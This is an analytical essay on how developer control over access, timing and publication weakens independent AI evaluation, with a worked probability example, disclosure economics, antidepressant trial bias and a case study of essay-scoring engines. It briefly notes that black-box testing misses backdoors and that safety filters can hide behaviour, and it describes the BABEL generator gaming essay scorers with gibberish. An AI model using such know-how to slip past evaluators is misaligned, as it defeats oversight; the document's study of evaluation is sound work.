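# Who May Test an AI System: Developer-Controlled Access and Independent Safety Evidence

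## How control over testing can skew the evidence

Independent evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means testing by someone other than the company that built it. Schools, hospitals, regulators and ordinary users want such tests because the company profits from a good result. But outsiders can test many AI systems properly only with the company's permission, which gives the company a say in how the tests are done. The company runs the software on its own servers, limits what customers may do with it through contracts and terms of service, and holds the records that would explain a puzzling result.

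A system's developer is the company that builds it and controls access to it, usually called a vendor when the customers are schools or hospitals. An independent evaluator is a person or organization that tests a system, is not owned by its developer, and is not paid according to the result. This standard is modest, since an evaluator can meet it while taking a fee from the developer or needing the developer's goodwill for access to its next product.

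The use of these terms varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside inspection of the companies that build the most capable systems, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. It uses "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, and "assessment" for work that may involve either or both. It defines an "audit" as an assessment systematic enough to assure other people that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

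### What an evaluator can have access to

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Anyone who uses a public chatbot has this kind of access. With white-box access, a tester can inspect or alter the system's internals. These include its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input).

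*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "grey-box access" for levels of access between black-box and white-box. Grey-box access includes seeing the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word, having a limited view of its activations, and being allowed to fine-tune it, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. The probabilities show why a little extra access helps. A black-box tester who wants to know how often a model will give a dangerous answer has to ask repeatedly and count the dangerous answers, while a tester who can read the probabilities can estimate the rate directly.

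Developers can give evaluators deeper access to a model while keeping the weights on their own machines. Under this arrangement, called structured access, the evaluator works through an interface or in a secure setting that the developer controls.

Testers may also need access to more than the model itself. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from a report on holding AI developers to account by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists documentation, data, code and models, along with the surrounding software that lets an evaluator run a model as its users would. Evaluators may also need to know how the company makes decisions about design, testing and release. Commenters told NTIA that lack of access to system components was one of the chief barriers to accountability.

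Access to internal documents can change how an evaluator interprets a test result. Suppose a chatbot declines to answer a dangerous question. The model may not know the answer, or the developer may have told it to refuse in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can read the system prompt may be able to tell. The difference matters a great deal if users later find a way around the instruction. Access to staff can similarly help answer questions about the organisation. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to get staff interviews and governance records, since querying a model can't show who inside the company can overrule a safety team.

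### Five decisions

A developer that controls access to an AI system can decide whether a test takes place, who runs it, what they see, when and for how long they test, which methods they may use, and what the public gets to read. These decisions can weaken a test even when the developer acts in good faith, for example when its legal department is cautious and its launch date is fixed.

A developer's choice of tester matters because testers differ in skill and in sympathy for the developer. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice as of December 2025, found that developers took part in outside assessments voluntarily and that evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. This dependence gives evaluators a reason to be lenient even if no one threatens them. Brundage and colleagues also cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about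 auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Limited access can also skew the evidence. Most outside evaluators in the survey had the same access as an ordinary user. Developers have security reasons for this, since leaked internal details could help competitors or attackers, but it leads to more false negatives, meaning tests that find no problem where one exists. The range of possible inputs to a language model is far too large to cover by sampling, and Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. A developer can also supply the system with every safety filter switched on, in which case the results reflect the filters as much as the model and are a poor guide to what happens once somebody gets past them.

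Too little time for testing can also skew the evidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run their existing tools and catch obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Starting late may also leave no time to fix what evaluators find, but if they start early, the developer may keep changing the model and give customers a version that nobody outside has examined.

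Developers can limit an evaluator's methods explicitly, such as by banning fine-tuning, or as a side effect of ordinary rules. A cap on queries per hour may leave an evaluator with too few answers to tell a real effect from chance. A ban on fine-tuning is a serious limit because fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour that a model retains but does not normally show, which gives a better idea of the worst the model can do. The developer may also choose the metrics and criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own, and not merely to confirm results on tests the company picked.

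Developers can also skew the evidence at the last stage, publication. Publication review is a developer's right to read an evaluator's report before release and ask for changes or redactions. Its terms are usually set in confidential contracts. Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. It requires no editing, because a developer can commission a report and leave it unpublished.

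### A worked example

The harm these decisions do depends on quantities that nobody has measured for most AI systems, such as the share of real flaws a given test would catch. A hypothetical case can still show how the decisions and these quantities interact.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 AI systems, 600 (30%) have a serious flaw and 1,400 are sound. An evaluator with full access finds 80% of the flaws. An evaluator with restricted access, such as black-box queries only or one week instead of four, finds 40%. Either evaluator wrongly flags 70 (5%) of the sound systems. Each system gets one test. A report is "adverse" if the evaluator flags a serious flaw and "clean" otherwise.

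With full access, the evaluator catches 480 of the 600 systems with serious flaws and misses 120. Another 1,330 sound systems also get clean reports, so 120 of the 1,450 systems with clean reports, or 8.3%, have a serious flaw. With restricted access, the evaluator misses 360 flawed systems, and the share rises to 360 of 1,690, or 21.3%. A buyer who put the chance of a serious flaw at 30% before the test should lower it to about 8% after a clean full-access report, but only to about 21% after a clean restricted-access report, even though the two reports might be identical word for word.

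The general formula is short. Let p be the share of systems with a flaw, s the share of flaws that the test catches, and f the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is then:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Restricting testing weakens the evidence by lowering s, the rate at which the test flags flawed systems. If s falls as low as f, the rate at which it flags sound ones, the formula returns p and the buyer learns nothing from the result.

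The restricted tests produce 310 adverse reports, of which 240 are correct and 70 are false alarms. If the developers withhold half of these and publish every clean report, the public sees 1,690 clean reports and 155 adverse ones. Only 8.4% of published reports are then adverse, although 30% of the systems have a serious flaw.

| Access | Adverse reports published | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Adverse share of published reports |
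|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| Full | Half | 8.3% | 15.9% |
| Restricted | All | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| Restricted | Half | 21.3% | 8.4% |

Restricted access and selective disclosure distort the evidence in different ways. Restricted access makes each clean report weaker evidence of safety. Selective disclosure doesn't change how informative each clean report is, because clean reports are published either way, but it distorts the record as a whole. Both lower the share of published reports that are adverse, since a test that misses flaws also produces fewer adverse reports. That share is 15.5% under restricted access with full publication and 15.9% under full access with half the adverse reports withheld, so a reader who looked only at the share could hardly tell the two apart.

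Restricted testing and withheld reports need different remedies. If developers had to publish every report, a buyer with one clean report from a restricted test would still face a 21.3% chance of a flaw. Better access for testers would help that buyer, but it would not make developers publish the reports they withhold.

This separation depends on testing each system only once. Suppose a developer can commission two restricted tests and publish a clean result if either produces one. If the tests err independently, a flawed system's chance of getting at least one clean report rises from 60% to 84%, and the chance that a system with a published clean report is flawed rises from 21.3% to 26.5%. With three tests, the second figure is 28.6%, and with more it approaches the buyer's initial estimate of 30%. Evaluators working under the same restrictions will probably miss many of the same flaws,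 however, in which case the extra tests help the developer less. The remaining risk is why Brundage and colleagues ask for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### Silence as bad news

One argument in economics is that sellers should gain nothing by withholding test results. If buyers know that a seller has a result but has not shown it, they can assume the worst, so the seller might as well show it.

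*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether the law needs to make sellers disclose what they know, as well as forbidding them to lie. Its example is a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples afterwards, so the seller cannot get away with a false label but can still use a vague one, such as "at least six apples". A seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more, so the box must contain exactly six. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. A seller with even one apple can foresee this and will put the exact number on the box. Economists call this process, in which every seller except the very worst gains by disclosing, unravelling.

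Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with any number of facts about a product, who may conceal facts but cannot misstate them. The salesman can always tell everything, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full facts would. If the opinion were sometimes better, buyers would overrate products on average. Buyers who understand the salesman's motives do not make that error, so concealing facts never gives them a better opinion of the product than full disclosure would.

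In the worked example, suppose a buyer knows that a system went through a restricted test but finds no report. Developers withhold only adverse reports. If they withhold a representative half of these, 120 of the 155 missing reports concern systems with real flaws, so the system has a 77% chance of a real flaw. A published adverse report implies the same chance (240 in 310), so the developer gains nothing with this buyer by withholding the report.

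The 77% figure assumes that clean reports are always published. But some projects run out of money or lose the one person who was going to write up the results. If one clean report in ten went unpublished for such reasons, the chance of a flaw when a known test is unpublished would fall to 48%. That is still well above 30%, but a developer could more easily claim that nothing sinister happened.

A bigger difficulty is that buyers have to know there is something to disclose. In Grossman's example, they know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom says explicitly that the buyer can, in effect, check a salesman's claim to have reported everything, and does not explore the case where the buyer cannot tell how many facts the salesman has.

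Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the mechanism. A seller may have no evidence and cannot prove this, so a seller with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Buyers who treated every silence as the worst possible news would be wrong about the sellers who had nothing to report. They therefore assume something less bad, and sellers with bad results benefit by staying silent.

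The worked example shows how large that gap can be. Suppose a buyer thinks it as likely as not that a given system went through a restricted test, developers withhold half of their adverse results as before, and no report has appeared. By far the most likely explanation is that there was no test, so the chance of a flaw is 33%, barely above where the buyer started. The chance is 49% for a buyer who is 90% sure that a test took place, and reaches 77% only for one who is certain. These figures assume that developers do not choose which systems to test based on how sound the systems look. A public list of tests, drawn up before anyone knows the results, would therefore provide much of the benefit of a rule requiring developers to publish. AI has been some way from having such a list. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models, sometimes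 do not name outside evaluators that the developer has used.

Other assumptions behind full disclosure can also fail. Disclosure may have a cost, in which case sellers withhold results that fall below some threshold. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a case where the hidden fact is the age of an observation. Any cost of certifying that age rules out full disclosure, and senders certify fresh observations but stay quiet about stale ones. A developer whose only outside test covers an earlier version of its model is in a somewhat similar position. Buyers also have limited attention. When Milgrom lets the buyer take in only a few facts out of many, the salesman reports the most favourable few. The buyer correctly infers that the rest are no better than the worst of these, but never learns how much worse they are.

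Outside information can counter a developer's incentive to withhold results. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to the case where investors learn bad news from another source. A manager who has been withholding a poor result may then release it to show that things are less bad than investors fear. If the same holds for AI, tests that outsiders can run without permission may lead a developer to release some of its own results. Secrecy can also lead to more research. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a 2009 model by Henry in which a sender who investigates in private may do extra research to offset the receiver's suspicion that the published results are selective.

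Even a developer that publishes every result can influence conclusions by deciding which tests to allow. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full result. The judge starts with a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and wants to reach the correct verdict, so convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less precise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means guilt and innocence are equally likely, so the judge convicts all 60, even though the prosecutor has hidden nothing and the judge has reasoned correctly.

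### A measured precedent: antidepressant trials

Measuring selective disclosure requires a complete list of the tests, including unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a nearly complete list for new medicines. A drug company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. The company must set its methods in advance and later submit the results obtained by those methods, along with the raw data.

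*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal articles reporting those trials. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment, and 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive outcome. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

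Publication also inflated the drugs' apparent effect by about a third, from 0.31 in the FDA data to 0.41 in the journals. These figures are the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores, a standard measure on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

The worked example does not account for the 11 recast trials. In each one, the result for the outcome the company had named in advance was not statistically significant, and the article emphasized a more favorable result. Nine of the articles omitted the original outcome altogether. In the example, this would mean turning an adverse report into a clean one, which makes each clean report less reliable. If adverse reports from the restricted tests were handled in the same proportions as those 36 trials, only about 1.4% of published reports would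 be adverse, and the chance that a system with a clean report has a flaw would rise from 21.3% to 24.3%.

Later work has broadly confirmed the pattern and shown that it can change. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74 and found that 98% of the positive trials had been published, compared with 48% of the others. Of the 15 trials that journals reported as negative, five had abstracts that presented the result favourably, for example by concluding that the treatment worked. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of the literature, found examples of such bias in 40 medical conditions.

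Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones had been published in a form that agreed with the FDA's verdict. They estimated that honest reporting of negative trials had risen from 11% to 47%, and that the inflation of the apparent effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Between the two sets of trials, new rules had required companies to register trials publicly and report the results. The rules may well explain the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs is a small sample.

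The comparison is a limited guide to AI. It measures selective disclosure but not restricted access, since the companies ran these trials themselves and the regulator received the raw data. Turner and colleagues probably also counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them, whereas an AI developer that withholds a report is solely responsible for its absence.

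The missing evidence was also of a different kind, because these trials tested whether a drug works, while most of the AI tests at issue look for faults. A trial without a significant result does not show that the drug is useless, and all 12 drugs did beat placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA data. An adverse report on an AI system can also be a false alarm, as 70 of the 310 were in the example. A drug also stays the same from year to year, so a trial from 1995 still applies to the pill on sale today, but developers update AI systems all the time, often without letting outsiders test them again.

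The largest difference between the antidepressant trials and AI evaluations is that the trials were registered. The 51% figure could be calculated because a regulator knew about all 74 trials. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that evaluations of the most capable AI systems typically took place under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. Anyone who wanted to repeat the antidepressant study on AI would have the published reports but no list of evaluations to check them against.

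## Essay-scoring software in schools and admissions tests

Automated essay scoring uses software to mark student writing. Ellis Page developed the idea in the 1960s, and testing companies now use such software in admissions tests and sell it to schools and state governments. The companies decide which outsiders may test the software. Some of the best-known evidence about it comes from a researcher they denied access.

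### How the software arrives at a score

Essay-scoring software cannot directly judge whether a student has chosen words well, but it can count the uncommon ones. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Les Perelman calls such a count a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that examiners care about. Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a prominent critic of the software.

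To build a scoring engine, a company takes a large collection of essays that human readers have already scored and measures the same proxies in each one. It then gives every proxy a weight, choosing the weights so that the totals come as close as possible to the readers' scores. In its simplest form, the engine is a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a proxy, such as average word length, and each w is its weight. The second version of e-rater, one of the main commercial engines, used the rarity of the words and their length in letters as proxies for vocabulary. For organisation and development, it counted the sections of the essay (roughly, its paragraphs) and measured their average length. Engines may also compare an essay's vocabulary with that of essays that readers scored highly. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (Perelman, 2017) points out that some of these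 techniques ignore word order.

Proxies work as long as students who write well also tend to write more and know more words. This can stop being true once students learn what the engine counts, since anyone can memorise a list of rare words.

E-rater belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate school applicants and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Its main rivals have been Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor and Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric. All three companies have also sold classroom products that give students feedback on their writing.

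The vendors' main evidence has been that their engines agree with human readers. This was a natural choice, because the engines' weights are already set to match human scores and a state that wants to replace its readers wants the same scores for less money. But agreement is weak evidence if the readers themselves score poorly. Randy Bennett, a senior researcher at ETS, has argued that matching the readers used in large-scale tests does not show that a score is valid, and that the comparison should be with experts. Perelman (2016), in *Response to the letter from the Dr. Jack R. Smith*, notes that Pearson had advertised for graduates in any subject to score state tests at $12 an hour, and expected them to score 20 to 30 essays an hour. Readers working at that speed may well rely on length and vocabulary too.

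### The 2012 vendor comparison

In 2012 Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, compared nine essay-scoring engines with human readers. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation paid for the work. Eight engines came from testing companies and organisations, including ETS, Pearson and Vantage, and the ninth came from a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Six states supplied 22,029 essays in eight sets, one for each question. The vendors trained their engines on essays with known scores, then used them to predict the scores of other essays.

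Shermis and Hamner used five measures of agreement. Exact agreement is the share of essays to which two scorers give the same mark, and a looser version also counts marks one point apart. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, and a statistic called kappa, which corrects exact agreement for chance. Quadratic weighted kappa also treats a near miss as a smaller error than a wide one:

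κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got score i from one scorer and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two scorers' marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Testing researchers commonly treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value.

Shermis and Hamner concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to those of human readers. The University of Akron went further in its press release, announcing "virtually identical levels of accuracy". Tom Vander Ark, who co-directed the study, said it had shown "conclusively" that the systems were fast, accurate and cost-effective. Jon Cohen of the American Institutes for Research, a vendor whose engine had taken part, complained that the claims "wander a bit too far from the shores of our data" (quoted in Quillen, 2012, *Study Supports Essay-Grading Technology*).

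The vendors had also limited what Shermis could do with the data. In March 2013 he conceded to Inside Higher Ed that he had not run a regression analysis, a standard way of testing relationships in data, because he had agreed not to as a condition of testing software from major vendors, including Pearson and McGraw-Hill. Perelman describes a wider restriction that covered any statistical test comparing the vendors' scores with the human ones. He cites the interview and a 2016 chapter by Bennett and Mo Zhang, another ETS researcher. The research team later released the raw test scores for seven of the nine engines. The other two vendors refused, even though the data did not identify them.

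In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (first published in 2013), Perelman (2024) argued that Shermis and Hamner's study did not support its conclusion and that they should consider retracting it. He objected first that they had never defined the writing ability they were trying to measure. Readers had marked half of the essay sets for content alone. One question asked students to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed the right answers. In five of the eight sets, the average response was between 99 and 173 words long, closer to a paragraph than an essay. Shermis and Hamner had also removed all the paragraph breaks, so nobody could judge how coherent the longer essays were.

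Perelman's most technical objection was that the study measured agreement differently for people and machines. It compared the two human readers with each other, but each engine with a "resolved" score derived from the readers' marks. The table gives the agreement figures he took from the study, with the median of the nine engines.

| Essay set | Score the engines had to match | Exact agreement, two readers | Exact agreement, engines | Weighted kappa, two readers | Weighted kappa, engines |
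|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both readers combined | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2 (ideas, style) | First reader | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 (grammar, spelling) | First reader | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of the two | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of the two | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Higher of the two | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of the two | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
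| 7 | Both readers combined | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Both readers combined | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Using the higher of two readers' scores as the target gives an engine an easy advantage. Suppose an essay falls between a 3 and a 4, so that the readers are equally likely to give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4. The readers agree half the time, but the higher score is 4 in three cases out of four. An engine that always gives a 4 therefore matches the target 75% of the time without being any better than the readers at judging the essay.

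In set 1, however, the mismatch made exact agreement harder for the engines, because each reader chose from six possible marks while the combined score ran from 2 to 12. On weighted kappa, the typical engine did better than the readers in five of the nine rows, but the combined scores probably helped the engines, since two readers together are more consistent than one. Set 2 is the fairest comparison, because both the second reader and the engines had to match the first reader. There the second reader beat the best engine on ideas and style, with exact agreement of 0.76 against 0.70 and a weighted kappa of 0.80 against 0.74.

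Perelman also objected to the lack of significance tests. Nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures make 405 comparisons, so some engines were bound to look impressive by luck, particularly as each test set held only 304 to 601 essays. The vendors' condition kept out of the paper the tests that readers needed to separate real differences from chance, and Perelman says the paper did not disclose the condition. The condition did not force Shermis and Hamner to reach a favourable conclusion, and a full analysis might have helped some engines. By Perelman's count, 28 of the engines' 81 weighted kappas fell below 0.7, compared with one of nine for the human readers.

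Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that most of the criticisms didn't add up, and later disputed how much the choice of resolved score mattered. But his 2014 peer-reviewed article on the study was more cautious than the conference paper. He ended it with a long list of limitations and warned that an engine might match human scores by using features with no plausible link to the skill being tested, in which case accuracy alone would not justify using it. Bennett and Zhang also analysed the data and concluded that the engines had not matched the reliability of human readers, a conclusion that carries extra weight because their employer sold one of the engines.

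### Nonsense essays with top marks

Shermis's warning was easy to test on any engine that accepted essays from outsiders. In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, wrote a program called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator. A user entered one to three keywords, and the program produced a meaningless essay full of long sentences and rare words. The team met weekly and finished the program in four weeks.

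They tried it on the four engines they could access: e-rater, a classroom version of IntelliMetric called My Access, Carnegie Mellon's LightSide, and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online course provider edX. All four gave high scores to gibberish. The detailed results are for e-rater, which Perelman accessed by paying for ETS's online GRE practice tests. He submitted 19 pairs of essays, with one essay in each pair arguing a position and the other analysing an argument. Because e-rater gives weight to length, he made the essays longer by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together.

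The pairs scored between 4-4 and 6-6 on a scale of 1 to 6, and 16 of the 38 essays got a 6. Fourteen of those were 950 to 999 words long. One top-scoring essay contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

The experiment shows that an essay can get the highest mark from e-rater without making any sense. It does not measure how often e-rater misjudges ordinary students, who do not write like this. On the real GRE, a human reader also scores each essay. ETS researchers had tested a milder trick the same year, replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer and rarer ones, and found only a modest gain. Perelman replies that students could learn the strategy without the program, by padding their essays and memorising vocabulary, but the BABEL experiment does not show how much they would gain from this.

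The team could not test Pearson's engine. Michael Winerip, a *New York Times* reporter, had asked the company in 2012 to give Perelman access. Peter Foltz, a Pearson vice president and one of the engine's developers, refused because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". Anyone looking for false negatives has roughly the same aim. The refusal left the public with no evidence on whether Pearson's engine would have done better than the other four.

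### ETS's terms for outside research

ETS offered Perelman access on terms he found unacceptable. He had asked to compare Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, with the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word, using student essays from the Hewlett study. *Why ETS Might Not Want to Let Les Perelman In* (ncarbone, 2014), a blog post summarising Perelman's account in *The Washington Post*, reports that ETS wanted to review the findings and have Perelman correct any errors it found. If he declined the corrections, he could still publish, but without naming ETS or its products. ETS did not dispute the practice but denied that it was censorship.

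ETS could defend its terms, since they left the choice to publish with Perelman and a review can catch real mistakes. But a school deciding whether to buy Criterion would learn little from a report on an unnamed grammar checker. The terms also let ETS decide what counted as an error. This was an early form of the publication review that AI laboratories later negotiated with their evaluators. Perelman says he offered to show ETS the results and discuss them before releasing them, and refused only to let ETS control what he published.

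ncarbone admired Perelman's work but thought the companies' wariness made sense. They probably saw him as a provocateur who would test their products with prose that no student would write. The blogger suggested copying *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that buys the products it tests and asks nobody's permission. A teacher could buy Criterion, use it in an ordinary class and publish the results. Perelman replied that he had raised this idea with ETS, and that the company had told him its classroom terms of use barred published research without its permission. The complaint about artificial prose also fits BABEL better than the study he had proposed, which would have used real students' essays.

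Access did not depend on the terms alone. Perelman says another researcher applied to use Criterion around the same time and had no trouble. Critical results about e-rater were also published. In a 2014 study of 42 papers by students learning English, Dikli and Bleyle found that instructors had marked 118 missing or unnecessary articles ("a", "an" and "the"). E-rater marked 76, and 31 of those were false alarms or misidentified errors. By 2017, Perelman was taking all his examples from e-rater because, he wrote, the other vendors no longer gave academic researchers access. ETS therefore attracted most of the published criticism partly because it was more open, and a buyer who judged vendors by the criticism they received would have been misled.

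In 2018, ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor reported that they had built a detector that let e-rater flag BABEL essays as unusual. Perelman called this a solution to a problem that did not exist, because no student could run the generator during an exam. He also pointed to the scores in their paper, which a new version of e-rater had given to the flagged essays. Essays in data sets resembling the two GRE tasks got mostly 3s and 4s. About three-quarters of the 20,000 essays in a set resembling a teachers' licensing exam got a 5, as did almost all of those in a set resembling a TOEFL task. If ETS sends flagged essays to human readers, the detector protects the exam from BABEL essays, but it does much less about students who have learned to write the same way.

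### What ETS published about its own engine

Some of the most serious evidence against e-rater came from ETS. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012), by Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues at ETS, compared the engine's scores with human ones, overall and for different groups of test-takers. In a passage that Perelman quotes, the paper reports adequate performance with two exceptions. The engine scored test-takers from China about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than human raters did, and African American test-takers about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A separate ETS study that year, by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, found similar gaps.

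Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorise long passages, which a human reader might mark down as off topic but e-rater would not. Perelman suggests the grammar checks as another possible explanation. Engines often miss article errors, which are common among people whose first language has no articles, but easily spot the verb forms of African American dialects. Neither explanation has more than indirect support.

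No outsider could have found these gaps through the GRE practice site, because finding them required thousands of real exam essays, human scores for each and information about their writers. Only ETS had all three. Its publication of the results is a strong counterexample to the idea that vendors publish only flattering ones. ETS had also published *Stumping e-rater*, a 2001 study that Perelman cites as evidence that students can game the engine.

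But outsiders could not follow up on the findings. In 2012, ETS used e-rater on the GRE only to check the human reader's score, and a difference of more than half a point triggered a closer look. From 2016, ETS averaged the two scores when they closely agreed and brought in a second reader when they did not, so smaller gaps between groups could now affect a candidate's result. In 2020, Perelman asked whether the newer e-rater still had the same gaps, but only ETS had the data to answer.

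### PARCC and NAPLAN

The Hewlett study came out while two groups of US states, the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) and the Smarter Balanced Assessment Consortium, were designing tests for the Common Core, a shared set of school standards. Shermis said in a radio interview that the study showed both groups that machines had a role to play, according to *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning*, a blog post from Getting Smart, the firm that managed the project.

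In 2010, Smarter Balanced planned to have machines score all of its writing. By 2013 it had assigned 40% of the writing section to people because the technology had not advanced as fast as the group expected, one of its directors told Inside Higher Ed. By 2016, according to Perelman, it was not using machines to score English essays.

PARCC went further with automation, relying on a study by Pearson and ETS, whose engines were candidates for the work. In 2016 Jack Smith, Maryland's interim schools superintendent, answered a request for independent research by pointing to the study's list of references. Perelman checked all 31 and found that for 28 of them, the lead author and most of the co-authors worked for Pearson or ETS as employees or consultants. Foltz alone had written or co-written ten. The results may still be sound, and the ETS work on group differences shows that a vendor's staff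 can publish inconvenient findings. But few other people had enough access to the engines to do such research, so a state that wanted independent evidence could find little. Some PARCC states, including Massachusetts, had people score every essay.

Australia came close to using the software nationwide. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA), which runs the national school test NAPLAN, published a trial in 2015 of four engines that had all taken part in the Hewlett study. Its chief executive said all four had marked as well as the human markers, according to iTnews' *NAPLAN authority finds software can mark exams as well as teachers*. After an ACARA official told a senator that automated scoring typically did as well as human markers or better, ACARA gave the Parliament of Australia a list of supporting research. It included work by Foltz, as well as Shermis's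 2014 article, which contains the long list of limitations.

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union that opposed the plan, commissioned Perelman to review the trial. He reported in 2017 that ACARA had tested the engines on only 339 essays, chosen for convenience and all answering one question. ACARA had let each vendor present its results in its own way, which made the engines hard to compare. It had also said the Hewlett study showed that every engine agreed with the human markers more closely than the markers agreed with each other, which the published figures contradict.

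The oddest result came from MetaMetrics' Lexile Writing Analyser, which measures the complexity of a text and ignores the essay question. It had been the weakest of the nine systems in the Hewlett study, yet in ACARA's trial its marks for the quality of students' ideas closely matched those of human markers. Perelman took this as a sign that something was wrong with the trial. It might also mean that human marks for "ideas" mostly follow how complex the writing is, which would be a problem for the human markers as well.

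ACARA then proposed that a person mark every essay and a computer mark it again. According to The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*, Stanley Rabinowitz, the ACARA official who had answered the senator, said the comparison was "to prove that the computer can" do the job. Australia's education ministers decided against automated marking in December 2017, but said they could reconsider after further research. Teachers' groups had campaigned hard, so it is difficult to say how much Perelman's evidence influenced the decision. A 2022 white paper, described in the University of Sydney's *Robo-marking in Australian schools* (2022), predicted that the technology would arrive in the coming years and called for an independent advisory body.

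### Testing the Texas engine in 2025 and 2026

Texas has used automated scoring for most written answers in its state exams (STAAR) since December 2023. The Austin Chronicle reported in 2026 that the engine first scores every essay in English and people then check about a quarter. The engine also passes an answer to a human reader if the score falls between two marks or the language is unfamiliar. The Texas Education Agency trains the engine on 3,000 human-scored essays and says it compares the engine's scores with those of human readers throughout the scoring period. If the scores differ too much, the agency says it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers.

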